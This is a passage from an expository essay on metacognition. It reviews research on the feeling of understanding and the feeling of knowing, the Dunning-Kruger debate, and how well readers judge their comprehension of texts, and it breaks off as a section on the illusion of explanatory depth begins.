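Philosophers of science have argued about how much scientists should trust the feeling of understanding. J. D. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), holds that it often leads them to accept an explanation, and that it shouldn't. He traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who have learnt how something turned out to think that they could have predicted it. An explanation given after an event easily seems to make sense of it, because people already know what the explanation has to account for. Trout also points to the many confident explanations in the history of science that turned out to be false. He thinks that an explanation is good because it is accurate, and that scientists can have an accurate one without any feeling of understanding.

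Grimm argued in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009) that the feeling of understanding can be reliable if people's background beliefs are mostly correct. The doctor with the misleading totals, for example, saw correctly what the totals would suggest if the two groups of patients were alike, and went wrong because they weren't. With better data, the same good sense would have led her to the truth. On this view, doctors who explained fevers by an imbalance of fluids in the body were misled more by their medical beliefs than by their feelings, and the same feelings could serve a modern doctor well.

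Trout sensibly replies that scientists would first have to know that their background beliefs are correct, which they can't learn from the feeling. Grimm himself accepts in his later essay that people cannot establish by reflection whether their data are accurate or representative. The two positions are compatible on one reading. A scientist choosing which of ten ideas to test can reasonably begin with the one that makes most sense of what is already known, but she should judge whether it is true by the test, not by how satisfying she finds it. How far someone can trust the feeling also depends heavily on how often her earlier hunches have been tested. An engineer who finds out every week whether her repairs have worked has had a chance to learn when to trust it, while people who never have to explain how their household devices work tend to overrate how well they understand them.

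The feeling of understanding may be worth having even when it misleads. In 1998 the psychologist Alison Gopnik compared it to orgasm, which encourages people to have sex, and so to reproduce, whether or not they want children. In her view, the pleasure of explanation encourages people, especially young children, to keep building theories about the world. This could have helped our ancestors if their theories were right often enough, but it doesn't show that any particular theory is right. Her account also concerns why people start looking for an explanation, but the feeling affects when they stop too.

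In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that because people can't investigate everything, they use a sense of clarity to decide when they have looked into something enough. Someone who understands a subject can easily sort new cases, see connections and explain things to others. So anybody who wants people to stop asking questions can offer them a system that makes all this feel easy. Such a system has an advantage over an honest one because it doesn't have to be accurate. Nguyen compares these systems to sweet food, which people can engineer to be far more appealing than anything nutritious.

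One of his examples is the conspiracy theory. A believer can explain almost any event by blaming the same few villains, and can quickly answer objections because anyone who objects might be part of the plot. His other example is the use of simple numbers to measure complicated things, such as university rankings or citation counts for researchers. A manager with a table of scores can compare people and justify decisions in seconds. The scores may be correct and still leave out most of what matters, and people have less reason to ask what is missing when the scores make things look clear.

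When something feels unusually clear, a person can take that as a reason to examine it further, but someone who did this every time would never finish anything. The greatest danger is that people who stop too soon also miss the evidence that they did. If no friend had asked about the second high tide, the reader of the chapter on tides could have felt for years that they understood it.

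## How does a person tell what they know from what they do not?

Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still feel sure that they know it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Like the feeling of understanding, it comes before people have shown what they can do, but it is easier to study because a name is either right or wrong.

There are two main explanations of how people judge what they know. One is that the mind detects a stored answer directly, even when the person cannot recall it, which would be a kind of privileged access. The other is that people infer that they know something from cues, such as how familiar the question looks or how much comes to mind, so their judgment can only be as good as those cues.

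### Predicting an answer that won't come

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the feeling in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. He asked them general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When people could not answer, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. They then took a multiple-choice test, where the options for that question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Their predictions were fairly accurate. Psychologists have since repeated the experiment dozens of times, with groups including children, older adults and geography students, and usually find that the predictions are better than chance but far from perfect.

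Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, tested how well people can predict which missed answers they will recognise. Their 32 students answered questions until each had missed 21, then compared the missed questions with one another and judged which answers they were most likely to recognise. On a test with four options, they recognised 49 per cent of the answers, and the average gamma between their judgments and their results was .29. This means that when a student ranked one question above another and recognised the answer to only one of them, it was the higher-ranked question about 65 times in 100.

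Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests probably make the feeling of knowing look less accurate than it is, so the researchers also flashed some of the correct answers on a screen. Each answer appeared for about 27 thousandths of a second at first, then for slightly longer each time until the student could read it. Students tended to need fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew, though the link was weak (a gamma of −.16). So the feeling partly reflected what was in their memory, even when they had no options to choose from.

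Hart thought that memory has a monitor, which registers whether an answer is stored before the person retrieves it. Such a monitor would let people give up at once on questions they had no answer to and avoid relearning things they already knew. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, does not think people have such a monitor, which he compares to a computer directory that lists the files on a disk without opening them.

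### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) describe how people use such judgments to manage their learning. They divide thinking into two levels. At the object level, a student learns French words and recalls them. At the meta-level, the student has a rough model of how the learning is going. Monitoring updates this model with information from the object level, and control is the student's use of the model to start, continue or stop studying.

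A student learning vocabulary for an exam first decides how well they need to know each word, allowing for what they will forget before the exam. They then study a word and judge whether they know it that well. If they think they don't, they keep studying it, perhaps with a different method. Otherwise they move on to the next word. A student who overestimates how well they know a word will therefore stop studying it too soon. In an experiment by Nelson and a colleague, people studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, but later recalled only 49 per cent of the items.

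Dunlosky (1994) found that people predicted their later recall of words more accurately if they waited a while before judging. One likely reason is that a word judged immediately is still in short-term memory, where it feels well learnt. After a delay, people have to retrieve the word from long-term memory, so they are in effect testing themselves.

Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument. They examine what introspection gets right and what it distorts, as someone might study a telescope. They accept Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that introspection can be wrong, but add that people act on it anyway, so explaining why a student stopped studying requires knowing what the student believed.

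In their own first experiments, in 1976, this instrument was consistent but almost useless. People saw pairs of numbers and words once each, then judged which words they would be most likely to recognise. If they chose A over B and B over C, they nearly always chose A over C, yet their judgments hardly predicted which words they recognised. The two psychologists compared this to a fun-house mirror, which shows the same distorted image every time. They eventually concluded that the words had not entered long-term memory well enough for people to monitor them. Later groups who had correctly recalled each pair before the test made better predictions. So the consistency of someone's judgments about what they know is not much evidence that the judgments are right.

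### Detecting an answer or judging by signs

The division into two levels leaves open whether the meta-level receives its information from Hart's monitor or infers it from cues. Researchers can test this by changing the cues without changing what people know. If people consult a monitor, their feeling of knowing should stay the same.

In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter used arithmetic to test how people judge whether they know an answer. People saw problems such as 23 + 39 repeatedly, and each time had less than a second to choose whether to recall the answer or work it out. Recalling it earned more points, but they then had to answer almost immediately. As people saw a problem more often, they chose recall more often, which was sensible because they were learning the answer. Later, Reder and Ritter showed them problems with familiar numbers but a different operation, such as 23 × 39.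 The familiar numbers made people feel that they knew an answer they had never learnt, so they chose recall about as often as if they had practised that very problem.

A monitor that detected stored answers would have found none for 23 × 39. Some people probably overlooked the multiplication sign in their hurry, but a monitor that takes less than a second and ignores the sign would not be much use. The experiment does not show whether people would make the same mistake with more time to think.

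Koriat thinks people use a different cue: they start searching for the answer and judge whether they know it by how much comes to mind and how easily. Earlier studies had found that people have a stronger feeling of knowing when they can recall part of the answer. In 1973, for example, Merrill Blake asked people to memorise three letters. Those who later recalled two correctly were more likely to think they would recognise all three than those who recalled none. But Blake counted only correct letters, so her result could also mean that people can sense which letters are correct. To distinguish between the two explanations, Koriat had to look at the wrong letters too.

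He showed 30 students at the University of Haifa 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, the students named ink colours for 18 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing, and then reported as many letters as they could remember. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing for the string if any letter they reported was wrong, so they had little reason to guess. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to recognise the string among eight options, and then tried to pick it out.

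| Letters reported, right or wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average feeling of knowing (0–100) | 17.9 | 20.8 | 40.1 | 63.7 | 87.6 |
| Strings recognised (%) | 11.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 69.7 | 90.0 |

Koriat compared reports with the same number of correct letters. In 19 of 20 comparisons, people had a stronger feeling of knowing when they reported more wrong letters, even though they were usually worse at recognising the string. In two cases, students mistakenly reported all four letters of the previous string, and their feeling-of-knowing ratings for the current one averaged 90.

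The students could still predict their results quite well, with an average gamma of .55, because 88.8 per cent of the letters they reported were correct. Koriat thinks the feeling of knowing generally works for the same reason, since most of what comes to mind is right even though people cannot tell directly whether it is.

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and says "I know this" whenever an answer occurs to her, which happens 60 times. If 54 of those answers are right, her feeling is correct nine times out of ten. If the questions are trick questions, such as the capitals of countries with a more famous city, perhaps only 15 of the 60 answers are right, so she is usually wrong even though she judges her knowledge in the same way. When students matched foreign words in an experiment, Koriat found that their feelings predicted the right answers on items that most people got right, and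 the wrong answers on items that most people got wrong. Koriat (1995) found a similar reversal with general-knowledge questions.

A defender of direct access could reply that people can partly tell whether an answer is right. Koriat agrees, but argues that this is because correct information usually comes to mind more easily than incorrect information, so people can use ease as another cue. This is plausible, but it makes the two theories harder to tell apart. A strong memory makes an answer come easily, so judging by ease is nearly the same as reading the strength of the memory. The evidence counts most clearly against a monitor that detects the right answer even when the search has gone wrong, and less clearly against the idea that people have a rough sense of how strong a memory is, whether or not it is a memory of the right thing.

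If people judge what they know by cues, someone else might be able to use the same cues. In Koriat's experiment, anyone who saw the letters a student reported could have counted them, and would probably have predicted the student's result about as well as the student did. In everyday life, the fragments that come to mind are usually private. Even so, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) found that the difficulty of the questions, judged by other people's results, predicted a person's memory better than the person's own feeling did, as with Metcalfe and Wiebe's puzzles. One might have hoped for the opposite, because knowing that 70 per cent of people know the capital of Delaware doesn't tell us whether a particular person does.

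### Which cues people use

In 1997 Koriat distinguished three kinds of cue people use to judge how well they have learnt something. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as whether the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of learning, such as how often someone has studied the pair. Mnemonic cues are part of the person's own experience, such as how familiar a word seems or how quickly it comes to mind.

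People can interpret intrinsic and extrinsic cues using their beliefs about memory. For example, a student may expect to remember "bread–butter" because related words are easier to learn. An observer could make the same prediction, just as observers can apply the causal theories that Nisbett and Wilson described. Mnemonic cues are different because only the student knows how quickly "butter" came to mind. If people have privileged access to what they know, it is probably largely access to such cues.

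Private information can also mislead. In 1998 Aaron Benjamin and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and had them predict which of their answers they would later be able to list from memory. People expected to remember the answers that had come quickly, but they remembered more of those that had come slowly, probably because they had spent longer thinking about them. The speed of an answer indicated how well they knew the fact, but not whether they would remember answering the question.

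Koriat argued that people give extrinsic cues too little weight. He and his colleagues later found that students who expected a test in a week predicted they would remember about as many words as students who expected one within minutes. The words felt just as familiar to both groups, and the students did not think to apply their knowledge that people forget things. People also overlook the benefits of some methods of study. *Accuracy, Causes, and Consequences of Monitoring One’s Own Learning and Memory* describes six experiments in which people guessed the second word of a pair before they saw it. Wrong guesses helped them learn the right word if the two words were related in meaning, but their judgments did not reflect this.

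### Knowing at once that one doesn't know

Most people asked for Charles Dickens's shoe size can say immediately that they don't know it, without first going through everything they know about Dickens. Nelson and Narens began their research partly because this puzzled them. Experiments had shown that people can correctly say "no" faster than they could search their memory, which left open how they could know that an answer was missing.

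Hart's monitor would explain it, but so would cues. If the question contains a name that a person has never heard, they can say "no" before they look for an answer. If the name is familiar, they may start a search and notice that nothing comes to mind. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey found evidence for this in 1981. They taught people facts about imaginary characters and told them that certain things were unknown, such as whether John had a pencil. People then took longer to say "don't know" about the pencil than about things nobody had mentioned. Once something relevant comes to mind, a person has to check whether it answers the question.

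Nelson and colleagues found that people search longer before giving up when they feel that they know an answer. This is a good use of time if the feeling is right, but if it is wrong, they may spend a minute trying to recall something they never knew. People may also give up too early. Koriat describes questions that bring almost nothing to mind at first, although relevant memories accumulate faster later. Someone may say "I don't know", start talking about something else, and then remember the answer.

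Unfamiliar words can have the same effect. The reader of the chapter on tides may not recognise the term "neap tides" and so may immediately say they don't know what causes them. If the friend asks instead why tides are weaker at half-moon, the reader may be able to work out that the Sun and Moon are then pulling at right angles. The quick "no" was reasonable because the reader had no answer stored under that name, but it misjudged what they understood.

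How readily people admit ignorance also depends on how sure they want to be before they answer. Nelson and Narens report that people give more wrong answers to memory questions after taking marijuana, and that climbers gave fewer at high altitude on Everest, but that the number of right answers stayed the same in both cases. So a person who says "I don't know" more often than another may be more cautious rather than less knowledgeable.

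### Are the people who know least the worst judges?

Answering a question and judging the answer seem to require some of the same skills. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people with little skill make mistakes and, for the same reason, lack the ability to recognise them. They tested students at Cornell University on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to estimate how they compared with other students. The humour test compared students' ratings of jokes with those of professional comedians.

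The weakest quarter of students scored at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd. The strongest quarter underestimated themselves. On the logic test, for example, they scored at about the 86th percentile and put themselves at about the 68th. When Kruger and Dunning gave some students a short lesson in logic, the weakest ones lowered their estimates of how well they had done before the lesson. The theory predicted this, since the lesson helped them see their mistakes.

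The same difference between the quarters appears when all students have equally little insight, so it does not show that weak students have less. Suppose all students tend to think they are above average, and their estimates depend only slightly on their actual position. Each starts at the 65th percentile and moves up by one fifth of the distance between their true percentile and 50, or down if they are below 50.

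| Students | Average percentile on the test | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Highest quarter | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

This closely resembles what Kruger and Dunning found, but the weak students are using the same rule as everybody else. The estimates vary less than the scores because of regression to the mean: when two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Luck contributes, because the lowest quarter includes some fairly good students who had a bad morning and may have based their estimates on how they usually do. People also tend to rate themselves highly, which raises all the estimates, making those of the weak students less accurate and those of the strong students more accurate.

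Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this argument in 2002. When they removed either regression or the general tendency to rate oneself highly from their own data, weak students no longer misjudged themselves more than strong ones did. Kruger and Dunning replied that in their data the difference remained after they allowed for the unreliability of the tests. In 2006 Katherine Burson and colleagues found that when a task is hard enough, most people think they have done badly compared with others, so the best performers misjudge their position most. This is hard to explain if skill always brings insight into one's own performance.

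Later researchers looked for patterns that the simple rule could not produce. If weak performers have less insight than other people, their estimates should be more scattered and should follow their scores less closely. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the estimated and measured intelligence of 929 people and found neither pattern. A year later, Rachel Jansen and colleagues tested several thousand people on grammar and logic and compared statistical models of how they estimated their scores. In the best model, weak performers were also worse at telling whether each answer was right, as Kruger and Dunning had claimed. The results may differ because people who have just answered 20 logic questions can consider how each one went, while people estimating their intelligence have to rely on a general opinion of themselves.

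Researchers agree that weak performers overestimate themselves but dispute why. A student who expects to beat most of the class but finishes near the bottom is badly wrong, even if the best student would have been just as wrong in the same position.

These estimates are also about calibration, and people with poor calibration can still have good resolution. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared people's resolution with how much they learnt. It combined 43 experiments in which a total of 2,406 people studied items such as word pairs and predicted which ones they would remember. All the tests required people to recall the answers, which avoids the problem of lucky guesses.

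People who remembered more had slightly worse resolution, with an average correlation of −.10 between the two. The researchers then ran two experiments in which Chinese speakers learnt Swahili words, and found correlations of −.28 among 102 people and −.27 among 481. In the smaller experiment they also measured learning with a separate test about details of paintings, and scores on that test had a correlation of −.23 with resolution. So the negative correlation was not just a result of using the same answers to measure both memory and judgment.

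The same people showed the pattern Kruger and Dunning had found. In the smaller experiment, the weakest quarter overestimated the share of words they would remember by 42 percentage points, while the strongest quarter underestimated it by 8. An invented example shows how weaker learners can overestimate themselves more and still have better resolution. Two students each study 20 words.

| | Weaker student | Stronger student |
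|---|---|---|
| Words they expected to remember | 12 | 14 |
| How many of these they remembered | 4 | 12 |
| Words they expected to forget | 8 | 6 |
| How many of these they remembered | 0 | 4 |
| Error in predicted total | 8 too many | 2 too few |
| Gamma | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The weaker student expected to remember far more words than she did, but she had expected to remember every word that she did remember. The stronger student predicted his total quite well, but he remembered four words that he thought he would forget. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in real learners and call it expert underconfidence. Good learners remember many items that they considered hopeless.

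This partly describes the result rather than explaining it. Remembering words that one expected to forget lowers gamma by definition, so we should expect people who did so to have lower gammas. We would still need to know why good learners fail to foresee that they will remember those words. The paper's title is also too strong. The correlation was −.10, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in resolution, so many good learners must also have been good judges.

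But the results do count against the common assumption that people who learn well generally know best which things they have learnt. They count less against Kruger and Dunning, whose argument was about skills such as logic, where people use the same ability to find an answer and to check it. The abilities needed to learn a Swahili word don't help someone judge how memorable it is. Explaining why there are two high tides is more like logic, because a reader who doesn't understand the explanation may also be unable to see what is missing from it.

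## How well do readers judge whether they have understood a text?

Readers who can't follow an explanation might at least notice when a text stops making sense. Psychologists have tested this by planting contradictions in what people read.

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, had 94 students read three short texts each, about the Black Death, inflation and politics in the media. Two of the three ended with a pair of sentences that contradicted each other. In the text on politics, for example, the second-last sentence described how often voters changed their preferences, and the last offered to explain "this stability" in their opinions. The students knew that some texts contained contradictions, and their task was to find them, with no time limit. After each text, they rated how well they had understood it, from 1 to 4.

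The psychologists counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction and still gave a rating of 3 or 4. The table shows the share of contradictory texts where this happened.

| How the last sentence put the contradictory claim | One-paragraph text | Three-paragraph text |
|---|---|---|
| As something the text had already mentioned | 6% | 23% |
| As something new | 15% | 51% |

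A phrase like "this stability" refers back to something earlier in the text, so readers look for it and find the opposite. If the same claim is worded as a new conclusion, they have no reason to look back, and they add it to what they have read. In summarizing their results, Glenberg and colleagues swapped the two kinds of wording, and apparently nobody noticed before the article was published.

Among students who missed a contradiction in the longer texts, 76 per cent (35 of 46 cases) rated their understanding highly, compared with 83 per cent (40 of 48) of those who found it. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether a student had noticed the problem. A student who found a contradiction could reasonably give a low rating, because the text makes no sense, or a high one, because it takes some understanding to see that. A student who missed it may also have understood everything else.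 Politeness towards the experimenters seems a less likely explanation for the high ratings. In an earlier version of the experiment, 95 per cent of readers were fairly or very certain that they understood a passage that contradicted what came before, and none of them said in interviews that they had noticed the problem but kept quiet.

Glenberg and colleagues suggested that readers assume they understand until they run into a problem, such as a technical term they don't know. This takes no effort and usually works. It works least well in an unfamiliar subject, where readers may not know enough to recognize a mistake.

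Children can miss even larger gaps. In 1977 the psychologist Ellen Markman asked children to help her judge the instructions for a card game. Players had to see who had the "special card", but the instructions never explained what made a card special. First-graders often realised that something was missing only when they tried to play. In *Realizing that you don't understand* (Markman, 1979), she found that children from third to sixth grade overlooked inconsistencies in what they heard, although they remembered the facts, could draw the necessary inferences and were willing to question the experimenter. Noticing an inconsistency required holding both statements in mind and comparing them, which the children didn't do unprompted.

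### Predicting one's scores

A missed contradiction reveals only one gap in a reader's understanding. To measure how well people judge their understanding of whole texts, most researchers have them rate how well they understood several texts, then test them on each. Maki and Berry introduced this design in 1984, and Glenberg and Epstein in 1985. According to Matuschak's notes on *Calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had university students read 15 passages and found that they were poor judges of what they had understood.

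Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined the results of 66 publications. Among readers who had no special help, they found an average correlation of .24 between how well readers predicted they would do on a comprehension test and how well they did. If we treat this as a gamma correlation, a student who rates one chapter above another, and scores differently on the two, is right about 62% of the time. With six chapters, there are 15 pairs to compare, and the student would get about nine right on average, while guessing would get seven or eight. Students who use such ratings to choose which chapter to reread will often choose one they understood fairly well.

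One reason for the low correlation is that many readers seem to judge how familiar they are with a subject instead of what they have learnt from the text. *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1987) reports three experiments that support this. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987), Glenberg and Epstein gave 16 texts on physics and music theory to students who had taken different numbers of courses in each. The students predicted fairly well which subject they would do better in, but within a subject, the more they had studied it, the less accurate their predictions were. Glenberg and Epstein's explanation is that a physics student thinks "I know physics" and rates every physics text about equally high.

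A friend who knew which courses the student had taken could make the same prediction without either of them reading the texts. So the students' success in predicting whether they would do better on physics or music is not much evidence of privileged access to what they understood. Jee, Wiley and Griffin write in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (2006) that people cited the other finding for almost 20 years as evidence that experts are worse than novices at judging their own understanding. That may be unfair to the experts. If someone expects to do well on all the physics texts and does, the correlation between their predictions and their scores will be close to zero because their scores hardly vary.

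### What readers judge and what the tests measure

People also misjudge texts on subjects that are equally new to them, which familiarity doesn't explain. Many researchers explain these errors with the psychologist Walter Kintsch's theory that readers represent a text in three ways at once. The first is its wording. The second is what the text states, however it is worded, such as that the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. The third is the situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes, combined with what the reader already knew. A reader with a good situation model of the tides can see that the Moon's uneven pull stretches the Earth's oceans, and would stretch them less if the Moon were farther away.

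A reader can remember the propositions and still have a poor situation model. Questions about details mostly test memory for the propositions, while questions that require inferences test the situation model. In one experiment, students answered both kinds of question after reading an article about Norse settlements. One detail question was which of four places the Norse settled first, which the article states. One inference question was which modern group most resembles the chieftainships of the Viking period. The correct answer was urban gangs, which the article never mentions.

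Some of the signs that readers use, such as their interest in the topic, have little to do with what they took from a particular text. Others reflect memory of the text rather than understanding of it. When Thiede and colleagues asked readers in 2010 how they had made their predictions, most said that they had considered how much of the text they could remember. This is a sensible way to predict whether they can answer a question about a stated fact, such as who settled where, but not whether they will see a connection that the text leaves unstated, such as a resemblance to urban gangs.

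In 2019 Griffin, Wiley and Thiede tested whether people misjudge their understanding because of the signs they choose to judge it by. They told some students to expect questions about details and others to expect questions requiring inferences, and gave both groups examples. They told a third group only that there would be tests. Everyone then took both kinds of test. The third group's predictions matched their scores on details better than their scores on inferences, as did the predictions of students told to expect questions about details. Only the students told to expect inference questions predicted their inference scores better than their detail scores. In another experiment, telling students what kind of test to expect helped even after they had finished reading. Since this could no longer affect how they read, it must have changed how they judged their understanding.

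These readers had some information about their situation models that they would not have used without being told. They thought that understanding a text meant remembering it, so they judged how well they would remember it. To that extent, their predictions were poor because they were judging their memory, not because they lacked information about their understanding.

### Five words from memory

A reader can also get better information about their own understanding by doing something with the text. In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003), 66 students read six encyclopedia articles of 1,100 to 1,600 words. One group wrote five keywords capturing the essence of each article as soon as they had read it. A second group read all six articles before writing the keywords from memory, and a third wrote nothing. All the students then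 rated how well they had understood each article and answered six questions on it.

*Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) reports that gamma, the correlation between students' ratings of their understanding and their test scores, rose from .27 without keywords to about .70 when students wrote keywords after a delay. At .70, a student correctly judges which of two articles they understood better about 85 times in 100. Students who wrote keywords immediately after reading were much less accurate than those who waited.

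In the next part of the experiment, the students learnt their total score, but not which articles they had done well on. They then chose which articles to reread and took a longer test, on which half the questions were new.

| Keywords | First test: articles they chose to reread | First test: the others | Second test: articles they reread | Second test: the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a delay | 27% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
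| Immediately | 43% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| None | 44% | 55% | 57% | 60% |

The three groups had done about equally well on the first test and chose similar numbers of articles. But the students who wrote delayed keywords chose the articles they had understood badly, while the others chose almost at random, even though they too had just answered six questions on each article. On the new questions in the second test, the delayed-keyword group scored 66 per cent, and the other two scored 51 and 55 per cent. Some of the delayed-keyword group's improvement from 27 to 71 per cent was probably regression to the mean, because a very low score on six questions is partly bad luck. But regression to the mean cannot explain why this group did better than the others overall.

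Thiede and colleagues attribute the benefit of the delay to what readers still remember. Immediately after reading, people can easily produce five keywords for any article, even one they didn't understand, because they have just seen the words. Half an hour and five articles later, the wording and many of the details have faded, but the situation model lasts longer. Keywords are then easier to write for articles that made sense, and people can use this difference to judge what they understood.

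Waiting does not help by itself. In *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues tested the delay separately from writing keywords. People were no more accurate if they only judged later, thought about the text after a delay, or read a list of keywords that someone else had written. Dunlosky did find that people judge their memory for words better after a delay, but they can hardly avoid trying to recall a word when they judge whether they will remember it. When they see the title of an article, they can rate their understanding without recalling anything the article said.

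A recent experiment with 70 Chinese students, *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, is also evidence against the idea that delay alone improves judgments. The students had better resolution when they judged immediately than after an interval. Some of them also tried to predict each text's contents from its title and what they already knew, which made their later judgments of informative texts less accurate. The researchers suspect that the students knew too little about the subjects to make useful predictions. Predicting may also have encouraged them to judge by familiarity, which they would have done too much anyway.

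### Other ways to improve the judgment

Summaries work much as keywords do. In *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy* (Thiede and Anderson), college students who summarised texts after a delay reached an average gamma of about .60, compared with .28 for those who wrote no summary. Later research found that people who summarised a text immediately tended to judge their understanding by how many details they could reproduce, while those who waited judged it by how well they could convey the main ideas.

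Concept maps, which show the connections between a text's main ideas, don't require a delay, because readers have to work out those connections to draw them. In a 2012 experiment by Redford and colleagues, seventh-graders who drew their own maps judged their understanding more accurately than those who had no help, but those who received finished maps did not. Wiley, George and Griffin reported in 2025 that sketching can help people judge what they have understood from illustrated texts.

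Rereading may help for a different reason, which is that people may need all their attention to follow a text the first time and have none left to notice how well they are following it. In 2008 Griffin and colleagues found that readers with poor reading skills or a small working memory (the ability to hold several things in mind at once) judged their understanding badly after one reading, but as well as other readers after a second.

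Across 28 comparisons between these methods and no help, involving 2,236 people, the pooled effect was g = 0.46, or slightly less than half a standard deviation. The average correlation rose from .14 to .41. An estimate that allows for disappointing results that may have gone unpublished is only a little lower, at g = 0.41. The results varied a lot between experiments. Expecting inference questions had the largest effect, while delayed keywords and rereading had some of the smallest. Explaining each part of a text to oneself while reading had no reliable effect in the two experiments that tested it alone, perhaps because people found it too hard to read, explain and judge at the same time. There were too few experiments on concept maps to rule out chance.

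On average, people who wrote keywords or summaries some time after reading understood the texts no better than people who didn't. But they were better at judging which texts they had understood, so they would benefit only if they then had time to reread the ones they hadn't understood well.

Most of the successful methods have people produce something they could get wrong, such as a summary or a map, and notice how well they do. Expecting inference questions seems to be an exception, because readers need only know what the test will be like. However, they have also seen sample questions, and some may silently try to answer similar ones about the new text. Glenberg and colleagues found that a pretest helped students, perhaps also because they could tell how well they were answering. The reader of the chapter on tides could test their understanding by shutting the book, reading something else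 for a while and then drawing the Earth, the Moon and both bulges. If they can't think of an explanation for the far bulge, that is much better evidence of how well they understood the chapter than how easy it was to read.

### Pupils and their teachers

Children often don't benefit from writing keywords or summaries. Engelen and colleagues tested 255 Dutch sixth-graders on six short texts about animals and geography. The average gamma was .17 for pupils who wrote nothing, .09 for those who wrote delayed keywords and .05 for those who wrote delayed summaries. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Pupils gave texts higher ratings when they had written down more main ideas or details, but neither predicted their scores. Across all the experiments with keywords, summaries and diagrams, the average effect was about half as large for school pupils as for university students.

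Pupils may find summaries so hard to write that they write poor ones even when they understood the text. They may also not know what a good summary looks like. In either case, they can't use their summary to check their understanding.

The pupils' teachers did no better than chance at predicting which texts a particular pupil had understood best, although they had the texts, the questions and whatever the pupils had written in front of them. The average gamma for the 14 teachers was −.02. Teachers are better at judging which pupils will do well, and in other research those judgments correlate with the pupils' results at about .63. The pupils' own average gamma was .10. One would expect this small advantage over the teachers if pupils had some private information about what they understood, but it may be no more than chance. Knowing the pupils may also have distracted the teachers. In a second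 experiment, 15 teachers who saw the keywords without the pupils' names did slightly better, with a gamma of .23.

Children's judgments also depend on the kind of text. Zagato, Pizzigallo and colleagues (2026), in *How sure am I?*, had 407 Italian pupils answer questions on a story and an informative text, and say how sure they were after each answer. Primary-school pupils judged their answers about the story as well as older pupils did, but they were overconfident about the informative text and about questions that required inferences. The pupils judged answers they had already given, so the study doesn't show how well they would have predicted their performance. But the pattern fits Kintsch's theory, because children know how stories usually go, which should help them form a good situation model of one.

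### Are the tests too short?

Researchers may have made readers look like worse judges than they are by asking too few questions. Suppose someone understands text A well enough to have an 80 per cent chance on each question, and text B well enough to have a 60 per cent chance. If each test has six questions, they will score higher on A 68 per cent of the time and higher on B 13 per cent of the time, and the rest will be ties. Even a reader who knew these chances and always rated A above B would get a gamma of only .67 over many such pairs of texts. With one question per text, the gamma would be .45. Early experiments suggested that readers could not predict their scores at all, but when researchers asked several questions about each text, readers did somewhat better than chance.

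Glenberg and colleagues examined this objection in 1987 and concluded that unreliable tests could not explain the poor judgments they had found. The keyword experiment supports this more simply, because the students who wrote nothing answered the same questions as those who wrote delayed keywords. The length of the tests therefore can't explain why the first group reached only .27 and the second .70, though it may have made both figures too low. But .70 is about as high as a perfect judge would get in the example with six questions, and it comes from only 22 people. Later experiments with keywords mostly found smaller benefits, so the .70 figure probably overstates what a reader can expect.

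The objection is more serious for the Dutch pupils. Each of their tests had five questions, and pupils who got one right were only slightly more likely to get the others right. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this kind of agreement and is close to 1 for a very consistent test, ranged from .24 to .45. A pupil's score on one text correlated with their total on the other texts at .46 on average, which is nearly as high as such unreliable tests allow. The scores therefore reflected how well a pupil reads in general, but gave very little information about which text that pupil had understood best. Neither the pupils nor their teachers could have predicted differences that were mostly luck. Yet De Bruin and colleagues used the same texts and questions in 2011 and found a gamma of about .40 for sixth-graders who wrote keywords after a delay. It would take longer tests to show whether that result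 was a fluke or the later experiment missed a real benefit.

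## Why do people overrate how well they understand how things work?

A reader who has just finished a text at least knows what there was to understand, but people also have a rough idea of how well they understand zips, locks, rainbows and hundreds of other things that nobody has asked them to explain. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people usually overrate this understanding, and often realise it once they try to write an explanation. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

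### Rating, explaining and rating again

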